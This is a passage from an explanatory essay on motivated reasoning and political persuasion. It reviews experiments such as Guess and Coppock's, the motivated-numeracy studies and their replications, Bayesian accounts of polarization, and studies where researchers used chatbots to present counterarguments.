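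Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 1,169 people watched two short videos about the minimum wage. Those who saw two videos in favour of raising it wanted a higher minimum than those who saw one on each side, by about $1.40 an hour among supporters of a rise and $0.60 among opponents. Two videos against a rise lowered the figure by $1.70 and $0.70 respectively. The other experiment, a harder test, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans less than three weeks after the mass shooting in Orlando, then the country's largest. Graphs about gun control barely affected opinions on specific gun policies. But among supporters of gun control, graphs suggesting that it doesn't work lowered support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

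Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was indistinguishable from zero. But an average can hide a few people who moved away from the evidence, and in the minimum wage experiment, opinions ended up more spread out in one of the mixed groups than among people who watched neutral videos. Some people may have responded more strongly than others, but the experiment can't rule out a little backlash. Guess and Coppock also cite two studies in which correcting a myth about vaccines made vaccine-averse people less willing to be vaccinated. They suspect that evidence might drive people apart when the two sides are insulting each other, which doesn't happen in a survey.

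### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that opposing groups can both move towards the evidence and still disagree. People in these groups tend to respond to the same information in the same direction and by roughly the same amount, so the distance between them hardly changes.

Suppose two camps rate their support for a policy on a 100-point scale, and their averages are 30 and 70. If both read a good argument in favour and move up 4 points, to 34 and 74, they are still 40 points apart. An observer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the argument had no effect.

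When evidence for a factual belief is weak, Bayes' rule can shift people with different starting beliefs by almost the same amount. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises a probability of 30 per cent to 34 and one of 70 per cent to just under 74. Small parallel shifts are therefore consistent with people reasoning well about weak evidence, but also with people being nudged a little by anything they read, however bad. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the evidence as well as its direction.

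Coppock typically finds that a newspaper article, an advertisement or a summary of research moves opinion by around five percentage points. In one experiment, 860 people on Mechanical Turk either read nothing or read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. The article raised support for the tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and political staff, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29.

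Coppock calls this clear evidence of parallel persuasion, and all four groups did move in the same direction. But the first pair of figures is only loosely parallel. Republicans already liked the flat tax more, and they moved about twice as far, so on Mechanical Turk the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 of a point. The article identified Paul as a Republican, which may explain part of the difference. Coppock excludes messages that only announce which group supports what, since those can push the two parties in opposite directions, but real political arguments rarely come without a named source.

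Coppock distinguishes a strong hypothesis, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak one, that it doesn't move people in opposite directions. He accepts that the strong one is false. No experiment in his book refutes the weak one, and the weak one is enough to contradict the usual reading of the 1979 study.

### Disliking evidence and learning from it

Guess and Coppock could also show where that interpretation went wrong, because 118 of their participants read one report on each side, as the Stanford students had. Supporters of the death penalty rated the report that found a deterrent effect as better conducted by 3.2 points, while opponents rated the other report as better conducted by 2.8 points. Supporters also reported that their views had moved 2.6 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against it. These results matched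 the Stanford ones almost exactly, in a different population and more than thirty years later. But when Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different reports, both camps had moved in the direction of the evidence.

The 1979 experiment soundly showed that people rate unwelcome evidence as poor, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that they fail to learn from it. A juror may think a witness is shifty and still leave the courtroom a little less sure that the defendant is innocent. The low rating may even be reasonable, if the juror has good grounds for doubting the testimony.

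Coppock thinks that theorists of motivated reasoning have mistaken people's feelings about a message for its effect on them. This seems right about the ratings, and it also weakens the evidence from the hostile thoughts that Taber and Lodge's students wrote down. But it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. Nyhan notes that people often accept an awkward fact and then interpret it to suit themselves, for example by changing whom they blame. A government's supporter may concede that unemployment has risen but blame the previous government. An experiment that measures only whether people believe unemployment has risen would record an accurate belief and miss the shift in blame.

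### Longer arguments and fading effects

Two short reports provide little contrary evidence, and a longer exchange might provoke more resistance. Researchers can test this cheaply by having a chatbot argue with thousands of people. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave people arguments against their views in several styles, keeping the facts and claims the same. One style used reflective questions so that people might persuade themselves. On average, people moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the side they had opposed, close to what Coppock found with newspaper articles.

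*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-stage experiment with 1,968 people, in which the language model GPT-4 tried to make people either more or less sure of their opinions. It succeeded only in making them less sure. This fits the table above, where unwelcome reports about the death penalty affected beliefs more than welcome ones did. The reason may be that people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side.

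These effects shrink quickly. In Coppock's experiments, between a third and a half of the original change was left after ten days, which would put the two camps in the example at about 32 and 72 or slightly lower. Coppock measured opinions again after thirty days in only one study, where the change had faded by day ten and then held steady. Among ordinary readers, the flat tax article kept 80 per cent of its effect on Republicans and 58 per cent of its effect on Democrats after ten days, but it kept less than half of its effect on the professionals.

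The effects vary a good deal. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an experiment in which people read a news story either for or against regulating hog farms. The two groups' support for regulation differed by 24 percentage points immediately and by 25 points three weeks later. Perhaps the gap lasted because few of them had thought about hog farms before or heard anything about them afterwards, whereas someone who reads an article about abortion will soon hear from the other side.

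In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, researchers showed 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change, two days or a week apart, and followed them for up to ten weeks. People who saw more messages kept the effect for longer, but the advantage was short-lived. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) followed people for eighteen weeks after they had talked to a chatbot about free trade or the moral question of whether to allow a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. All four kinds shifted opinion at first, and most of the changes were still there a week later, but only some lasted longer.

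The effect of a correction fades, and this explains much of what backfire once seemed to explain. In April 2011 Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. More Americans then believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. A survey taken only in 2012 would have suggested that the certificate had convinced nobody. Nyhan thinks that people drift back because politicians on their own side keep repeating the false claim, while the correction usually arrives once, if at all. Before the 2016 election, fact-checkers examined some articles on untrustworthy websites, but only 3 per cent of Americans who read one of those articles also read the fact-check.

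## Do better reasoners bend evidence more to suit their side?

In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the students who knew most about politics were among those whose opinions grew more extreme. Ideally, knowledge would instead help people see where the evidence points. Yale law professor Dan Kahan's explanation starts from what people stand to lose.

One voter's opinion about whether gun bans reduce crime has practically no effect on gun laws or anyone's safety, so being wrong does the voter no harm. But the voter may lose the trust of friends and colleagues by disagreeing with them. People therefore tend, without noticing, to read evidence in whatever way keeps their beliefs in line with their group's. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning. It should be rare, because few factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide along party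 lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. Where a belief does become such a sign, Kahan thinks reasoning this way serves each person's interests quite well, although a country where everybody does it will be slow to find out what is true.

If Kahan is right, better education won't end such disputes. Skilled reasoners have as much reason as anyone else to agree with their group, and they are better at finding grounds for doing so. The usual alternative explanation is that people disagree about these facts because many misunderstand scientific evidence. If so, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less than other partisans.

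### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the two predictions against each other with a hard problem about a small table. (They had first circulated the experiment as a working paper in 2013.) One version of the table gave the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
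|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better than those who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better (75 per cent), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it (84 per cent). Most people still conclude that the cream works, because 223 is much bigger than 107, or much bigger than 75, the number who used the cream and didn't get better. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer.

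They gave the problem to 1,111 American adults. Some saw the table about the cream. Others saw the same four numbers as the results of a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. One column counted cities where crime fell and the other counted cities where it rose. The researchers swapped the column headings for part of each group, so in the handgun version the correct answer was sometimes that the ban had reduced crime and sometimes that it had increased crime. Everyone chose which conclusion the study supported. They also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and scored 3.7 on average.

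Overall, 59 per cent of people gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. Of the top tenth in numeracy, 75 per cent got that problem right, but only 57 per cent got the gun ban problem right. Higher numeracy helped liberal Democrats when the table showed that the ban had reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed that the ban had increased crime. It hardly helped either side when the correct answer was unwelcome.

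The researchers estimated how much more often people read the gun table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points for people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 for people with seven. This widening of the partisan gap among people who are good with numbers became known as "motivated numeracy". The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true widening could be quite small. Only about 110 participants scored seven or more, which leaves around 14 from each side of politics for each version of the table.

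### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Kahan's team think the effect comes from how people decide when to stop thinking. Suppose the table shows that the ban reduced crime, but at a glance it seems to show the opposite. A liberal dislikes that answer and checks it, and if she is good at percentages she finds the mistake. A conservative likes the quick answer and stops there, so he doesn't find the mistake even if he is just as good at percentages.

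The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, point out that nobody in this explanation distorts evidence, because the liberal calculates correctly and the conservative doesn't calculate. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves because of what it implies for one's group, and neither person does this. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre therefore argue that the numeracy effect, even if it is real, doesn't support Kahan's theory. They also object that numerate people do the sums for the skin cream, where nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they skip the sums for the gun ban.

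Their conclusion depends on Kahan's narrow definition. Checking only unwelcome results seems a clear example of the one-sided search that Kunda counted as motivated reasoning. An accountant who rechecks only the bills that look too high will end up underpaying, even if every calculation is correct.

Selective checking can't fully explain this bias, though. In a 2020 experiment with 1,202 Americans, the easiest shortcut, comparing the two numbers in a row, always gave the correct answer. Partisans should have had little trouble with unwelcome tables, since checking would only confirm their first answer. They still got more unwelcome tables wrong than welcome ones, even when the sums were easy. Highly numerate people made fewer mistakes overall, but the gap between welcome and unwelcome tables was as large for them as for everyone else.

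### Trying to repeat the result

Most later experiments have also found that people read the table better when the correct answer suits their side. It is much less clear whether numeracy widens that gap, and researchers haven't always distinguished the two findings. Kahan and Peters reported replicating the effect with a larger sample, and Nurse and Grant found it among Australians reading a table about climate change.

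In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave students at Brown University nine problems each, on subjects including gun control, affirmative action and bias training for the police. The students did worse when the data contradicted their views, but this gap was no larger among the more numerate. The psychologist Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project, objected to calling this a failed replication, because the original experiment gave each person one table and Ballarini and Sloman gave each person several. Their sample was also tiny, and only 1 per cent of the students were conservative, so it could show almost nothing about how politics and numeracy combine. Ballarini and Sloman had warned that the sample might be too small. The objection seems right, so the study is weak evidence either way.

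Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, asked people to read a table about whether stricter border checks reduce radicalisation among immigrants. People's general outlook affected how well they read it, but the effect was no larger among the more numerate. Connor's team nevertheless report that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", by which they mean only the effect of outlook. The study is also not a clean test, because the team could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 people they had planned for, and everyone had to spend ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

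Lind and colleagues (2022) asked Swedes to interpret figures on refugees and crime. Whether people thought of themselves mainly as citizens of their nation or of the world, they interpreted the figures more accurately when they suited their views. More numerate people showed less of this bias, the opposite of what Kahan found.

The most thorough test so far was run in the United States. Kahan had argued that replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. So Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited a sample twice as large as the original from a panel designed to represent the whole country, and confirmed with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They reused the original numbers for five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability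 and higher taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

On gun control, the partisan gap was about 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 470 people saw the gun table, slightly fewer than in Kahan's experiment. Of the five topics, only taxation even loosely resembled the original result, and that wasn't significant either.

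A Swedish team led by Emil Persson published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* in 2021. Stagnaro and colleagues describe its findings as mixed, while Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro-Science Beliefs*, cite it as a failed replication. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the outcomes of two invented studies, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much their own attitudes swayed them.

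Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, returned to the gun-ban and skin-cream problems. They found that numeracy didn't widen the gap between people sorted by party and ideology, but it did widen the gap between people sorted by what they already thought about gun control and crime.

| Experiment | Participants | Subject of the political table | Did numeracy widen the gap? |
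|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | Gun ban | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 American students | Several | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | No |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 Swedes | Refugees and crime | No, it narrowed |
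| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Gun ban | Only when sorted by prior belief |

### Party or prior belief?

Yu and Opfer's split result points to a weakness in the original design. Kahan's team could randomly assign people to tables, but not to parties, and Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs about guns as well as their loyalties. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, and people check surprising results more carefully. A nurse who has seen a skin cream clear up dozens of rashes would do the same with a table that made it look useless, even though skin cream isn't a partisan issue. So the partisan gap could come from people's loyalties, their earlier beliefs, or both.

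Numeracy could also widen the gap between the parties even if loyalty plays no part. According to Yilmaz and Ståhl, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook has suggested that analytic people have more detailed beliefs about political subjects. If so, their responses to new information will differ more between the parties just because their starting beliefs are further apart.

Kahan's data suggest that expectations matter. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and thought many people of all political views may have expected a gun ban to fail. An expectation with that large an effect could easily explain some of the gap between the parties.

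Stagnaro's team tried to separate political loyalty from prior belief by asking people for their position on the topic before showing them the table. With both in the analysis, people did 8.1 points better when the answer suited their politics and 6.1 points better when it suited their prior belief. This leaves a role for loyalty, though perhaps a smaller one than the 8.1 points suggest, because a brief question measures beliefs only roughly and some of their effect may be counted as an effect of party. Kahan would also say that group loyalty shaped the prior beliefs, which is harder to test.

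People had to say what the study showed, not whether gun bans work, so their prior beliefs were irrelevant to the task. But someone who skimmed the instructions may have answered the second, more familiar question.

### Is one side worse?

In experiments, liberals and conservatives favour information that suits their politics to about the same degree, though each side tends to think the other ignores facts. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, testing whether people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average correlation between whether the information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

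Jonathan Baron and the psychologist John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers had chosen the issues and materials in these experiments for other purposes, often to provoke both sides about equally, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal a difference between the sides. Baron and Jost also denied that the experiments measured bias at all, because people who have good reasons for a belief are entitled to be more critical of a study that contradicts it. Showing that such people have made a mistake requires a standard of accuracy or consistency. Jost thinks, based on other kinds of evidence, that habits such as open-mindedness are more common among American liberals.

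The first objection is serious, and more experiments of the same type wouldn't answer it. The point about accuracy has less force against the table experiments, because a table has a correct reading. Researchers have found little difference between liberals and conservatives in those experiments too. Stagnaro's team found that numeracy didn't widen the gap among either liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans. Guay and Johnston (2022) used a similar numerical task to look for greater bias among conservatives and found "little evidence" of it, as Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues note in a report that re-examines the work.

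Briggs and colleagues initially suspected that liberals and conservatives might differ in numeracy, which would make it hard to compare them. This was sensible, since people on the right scored slightly higher on numeracy in Kahan's American sample, and people on the left did in Connor's European one. In the 2020 experiment with easier tables, liberals showed a larger gap than conservatives, but that sample included more liberals, and they may have held stronger views.

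### Separating accuracy from leaning

A table experiment gives a group average and shows little about how biased any one person is. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) used ideas from signal detection theory to build a test that scores individuals. Researchers first developed the theory for tasks such as picking out a faint sound from noise, where a listener may do badly because of poor hearing or a habit of saying yes too often. The theory scores the listener's ability to detect the sound separately from that habit.

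Stolp's team asked Germans whether each of 20 factual statements about climate and energy or about security and migration was true. Half of the correct answers suit the left and half suit the right. It is true, for instance, that making an electric car takes more energy than making one with a combustion engine, which suits the right. It is false that emissions per person in Germany are much lower than in China, and rejecting that claim suits the left. Accuracy (d′) and leaning (b′) are then:

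d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

b′ = z(share correct where the right answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 70 per cent into about 0.52 and 90 per cent into about 1.28. Percentages below 50 become negative, so 30 per cent becomes about −0.52.

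Suppose that ten statements are true and ten false, and that Clara and David both accept seven of the true ones and three of the false ones. Each gets 14 answers correct, so they would look equally well informed on an ordinary quiz, and each has an accuracy of 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05. Clara gets seven out of ten where the correct answer suits the left and seven out of ten where it suits the right, so her leaning is 0. David gets five out of ten where it suits the left and nine out of ten where it suits the right, so his leaning is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28 to the right.

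In the larger of two studies, with 1,359 people, those with more political knowledge leaned slightly more strongly in one direction or the other (a correlation of 0.15). Education was unrelated to the strength of the leaning (0.01). More accurate people leaned a little less overall (−0.09) and on security, but a little more on climate. Stolp's team read these results as a sign that people use their reasoning selectively to defend conclusions they like. The results do count against the idea that leaning is simply ignorance. But if skill made people markedly more biased, one would expect a clear positive correlation, and the correlation with political knowledge accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in how strongly people leaned.

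The accuracy score is also unreliable. In the first study, people's accuracy on one half of the test barely predicted their accuracy on the other, so weak correlations with this score mean little. The leaning score was more reliable, but it is more useful for comparing people than for judging a whole population, because the statements were not equally hard. On security and migration, the sample leaned to the right on average, but four of the six answers that suited the right were ones that at least three quarters of people got correct in the first study. Perhaps those facts were better known.

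The test also doesn't show why people lean towards one side. Participants see claims without data, so their answers depend on what they have read as well as on how they reason. Stolp's team accept that they can't tell motives from mental shortcuts. They did find that people's values, such as concern about immigration or the environment, predicted their leaning much better than party did. Once the analysis included values, party explained only another 2 per cent of the differences. This fits poorly with an explanation based on party loyalty, though it is less of a problem if the group that matters is a circle of friends with similar values. Some of the value questions were also very close to the test's topics, such as one that asked people whether the growing number of foreigners worried them.

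### Does thinking harder help?

Numeracy is only one kind of reasoning skill. Another is analytic thinking, the inclination to question a first answer, which psychologists often measure with problems that invite a wrong one. For example, many people say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now in first, but the runner is in second. In 2013 Kahan reported that Americans who did well on such problems were more partisan in the evidence they accepted. According to Yilmaz and Ståhl, surveys have found that the most reflective liberals are more likely than other liberals to believe that climate change is dangerous, while the most reflective conservatives are less likely than other conservatives to believe it. Researchers have found similar patterns in views on evolution and stem cells.

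In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand disputed the idea that better reasoners generally bend evidence more to suit their side. They showed true and false news headlines to 3,446 people recruited online and asked how accurate each one was. More analytic people were better at telling the true headlines from the false ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. If they had been using their ability to defend their side, they would have been more willing than others to believe false headlines that flattered it. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news mainly because they don't think enough. Rand later worked on the large replication of Kahan's experiment, which reached a similar conclusion about numeracy.

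Both sets of findings may be correct. People's answers to a survey about climate change draw on years of reading, and reflective people may have read more, much of it from their own side. An experiment with an invented table or an unfamiliar headline leaves out most of that history. Partisans who think a lot can therefore be further apart on an old dispute without being any worse at handling new evidence. Taber and Lodge's findings fit this explanation too, since their students differed in political knowledge, which is not the same as reasoning ability.

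How much people care about being rational may also matter. In a first study of 470 Americans, Yilmaz and Ståhl found that conservatives who thought analytically were more likely to accept mainstream science if they cared strongly about being rational, and less likely if they didn't. But a second study of 512 people didn't replicate this result for beliefs about science.

Some simple help with the data seems to make a bigger difference. Ballarini and Sloman showed some of their students the competing interpretations of each set of results, including the correct one, and asked them to pick the best before answering. Numerate students got 68 per cent right, against 43 per cent without this help, and the gap between welcome and unwelcome conclusions fell from 25 points to 3. The less numerate students' score fell from 28 per cent to 13, apparently because they couldn't tell which interpretation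 was sound. Yu and Opfer tried a method that needed less skill, drawing the proportions as shaded lines of equal length instead of printing four numbers in a table. Accuracy rose by 75 per cent, whether or not the conclusion suited people's politics.

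## Is it bias, or sound inference from different starting beliefs?

Someone who supports the death penalty reads a study that finds no deterrent effect and decides the study must be bad. She may be protecting her place among friends who share her view. But she may also have good reasons to believe that executions deter murder, and then a surprising result is some evidence that the researchers made a mistake. A chemistry teacher reasons the same way when a student reports that water boils at 60 degrees. Bias and sound inference would both lead her to rate the study poorly, so we can't tell from her rating which one produced it. Social scientists call this an identification problem. Kahan's gun table partly avoided it because the table had a correct reading, which most political information lacks.

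### Ana, Ben and the institute

Ana gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. A research institute that neither knows reports that the claim is false. Both give the institute a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. Neither Ana nor Ben has a preference about whether the claim is true.

If the claim is true, the probability that the institute denies it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the claim is false, the probability of a denial is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3/7 for both Ana and Ben. Ana's odds fall from 4:1 to 12:7, a probability of about 0.63, and Ben's fall from 1:4 to 3:28, a probability of about 0.10.

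The denial also changes how much they trust the institute. Ana thought a reliable source would deny the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5, so her trust drops to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or about 0.34. Ben thought a reliable source would deny it with probability 0.74, so his trust rises to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or about 0.60.

An observer would see Ana and Ben rating a source as more or less reliable depending on whether it agreed with them, much as the students did in the 1979 capital-punishment study. Yet both applied Bayes' rule correctly and had no motive to do anything else. Their disagreement can also spread to other subjects. Suppose the institute endorses a claim on another subject, and Ana and Ben both start at 0.5. Ben will go up to 0.74 and Ana only to 0.64, so they will disagree about something they used to agree on.

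But Bayes' rule takes the starting beliefs as given. If Ana had reached 0.8 by wishful thinking, every later step would be just as correct, and she would still be more confident than her evidence warrants.

### Why most experiments can't tell the difference

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common study designs. In "outcome switching", people read about identical methods that reach either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In "party cues", they read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the other side. Both designs are meant to change only the reader's motivation, but they change other things too. For example, an unwelcome conclusion is usually also surprising, and Ana's case shows that surprise alone can lower a rating. Baron and Jost base their objection to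 the experiments that Ditto's team combined on the same point.

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar point in 2019 about research on climate change. People who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible would produce much of the same data as people defending a side.

The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. Anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person without the motive who ends up with the same beliefs whatever the evidence. Suppose Carla's evidence justifies a probability of 0.5, but she would like the claim to be true, and this wish multiplies her odds by four. She then starts at 0.8, like Ana. The institute's denial takes both of them to 0.63, and their beliefs would stay equal after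 any further report.

Little's proof is as much a problem for people who defend partisans as for people who accuse them. A Bayesian explanation may fit someone's behaviour, as in the example of Ana and Ben, but that is not evidence that the person has no motive.

### Messages that carry no information

To get around the problem, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, sent about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk messages from which an unbiased reasoner should learn nothing. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, before Barack Obama took office, as 54 per million, and asked for the 2016 rate. Participants had to give a number that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the right answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News",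 which was always wrong. Participants had to judge which it was, and accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

Someone who guesses 50 thinks the answer is as likely to be above 50 as below it. True News would send her "greater" if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. Each has a probability of one half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither message should change her trust in the source. Ana's defence does not work here, because the guess already includes everything the person believed beforehand.

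Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama and Democrats would not. Across nine political topics, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party than when it suited the other party. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. The findings held in a second experiment a year later.

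On political topics, people also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones. A false message always pushes people further from the right answer, so this suggests their original errors came partly from the same wishes. When they could revise their guesses, they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and their greater trust in the welcome messages accounted for the difference.

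The weak point of the design is that people's guesses may not match their beliefs exactly. Suppose a Republican answers 50 but thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the figure is higher. If she initially thinks the two sources are equally likely, she should give a "greater" message a 55 per cent chance of being true and a "less" message 45 per cent, a 10-point gap that involves no motive. Thaler considered several versions of this worry. People spent about 15 seconds on welcome and unwelcome messages alike, so they don't seem to have reconsidered the question only when it suited them. The result also held among people whose upper and lower estimates were evenly spaced around their guess. These checks make this explanation unlikely, though they can't exclude it.

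Thaler's experiment is probably the best evidence that political wishes affect what people believe, but the effect is modest, and other tests have found no effect. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) studied 4,000 American adults, expecting to show that motivated reasoning helps explain climate change denial, but found no evidence that it does.

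### Settling on one explanation

Ana gave some credit to both explanations of the denial, that the institute is reliable and that it isn't. If she and Ben had each accepted only the explanation that made the denial more likely, they would have moved further apart. By Ana's estimate, an unreliable source was more likely to issue the denial (0.5 against 0.26), so she would have judged the institute unreliable and stayed at 0.8. Ben would have judged it reliable and fallen to about 0.03. The gap between them would have widened from 0.60 to 0.77, again without either of them wanting a particular answer.

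If a person who reasons like this also prefers one answer, a small push is enough to make them switch explanations. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this in a laboratory. There were two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer chose a cart and drew a ball from one of its urns. Participants saw the ball but not the cart, and estimated how likely the ball was to have come from urn X. A purple ball might point to X in one cart and to Y in the other. In some rounds participants earned the same whichever urn the ball came from, and in others they earned more if it came from X.

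Qiao used the rounds with equal pay to classify participants. More than 60 per cent were Bayesian, because they averaged over the two carts. About 17 per cent were "best-fit" updaters, who went with the cart that best explained the ball. The rest were "non-movers". The extra money for X raised the stated probability of X by 8.4 percentage points among best-fit updaters and by 0.5 among Bayesian ones. The average for all participants was 1.7, which doesn't show this difference between the groups.

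The share of people who are best-fit updaters is uncertain. It rose to about a third when the analysis allowed some types of people to answer more erratically than others. People with more extreme opinions about the economy were more likely to be best-fit updaters, but that finding comes from a survey that didn't pay participants for accuracy, and it doesn't establish whether best-fit updating leads to more extreme opinions.

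### What people hear first

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks whether it can ever be reasonable to grow more confident after reading mixed evidence. He first considers a dogmatist, drawing on a puzzle due to Saul Kripke. The dogmatist believes that capital punishment deters murder and concludes that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. Since it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence, the dogmatist ignores it.

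It is a mistake to dismiss new evidence as misleading because it conflicts with my belief, since the evidence may undermine that belief and with it my reason for dismissing the evidence. Kelly also argues that the order in which people meet evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. Suppose two equally good authorities disagree. A dogmatist believes whichever one she consults first, so her view could depend only on whose office is closer to her home.

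Psychologists can test whether people follow this principle without knowing the right answer to the question at hand. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used real American ballot propositions that had supporters in both parties. In the first of two experiments, 1,500 people learned which party's politicians backed a proposition, either before or after reading a reason for or against it. If party loyalty distorted how they read the reason, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first, but it didn't.

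In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue, so the assignment was no evidence that the proposition was good or bad. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, an intention to vote for the proposition was about 7 per cent more common in its assigned supporters than in its assigned opponents. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Preparing to argue seems to have changed what people concluded from the same information. This fits with *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), which concludes that earlier studies don't justify the belief that partisan motivated reasoning is everywhere.

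Kelly points out that the people in polarization experiments weren't dogmatists. Like Taber and Lodge's students, they paid more attention to unwelcome evidence. People are also better at finding a fallacy in an argument when they reject its conclusion. If I look hard at a study and find a real flaw, it would be odd to ignore it. On this view, I can have good reasons to become more confident after reading evidence on both sides.

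*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) challenges Kelly's defence, which it takes to imply that uneven checking is a rational practice. Someone who checks only unwelcome studies will find flaws only in those, like the accountant who rechecks only the high bills. She should suspect that the studies she didn't check have similar flaws, and discount them too. She should also give extra weight to an unwelcome study that survives a thorough check. If she does both, she can reasonably focus her checking on surprising results. Kelly's argument doesn't excuse people who accept whatever they didn't check and dismiss unwelcome studies in which they found no flaw.

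### Judging whether a source is biased

The institute in Ana and Ben's example was either accurate or random, but political sources often predictably favour their own side. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) imagine a politician who keeps defending their party's disastrous policies. Someone who tracked only accuracy would expect the politician to be wrong again, and so to condemn the party's next policy if it is a success, whereas most people would expect the politician to praise it.

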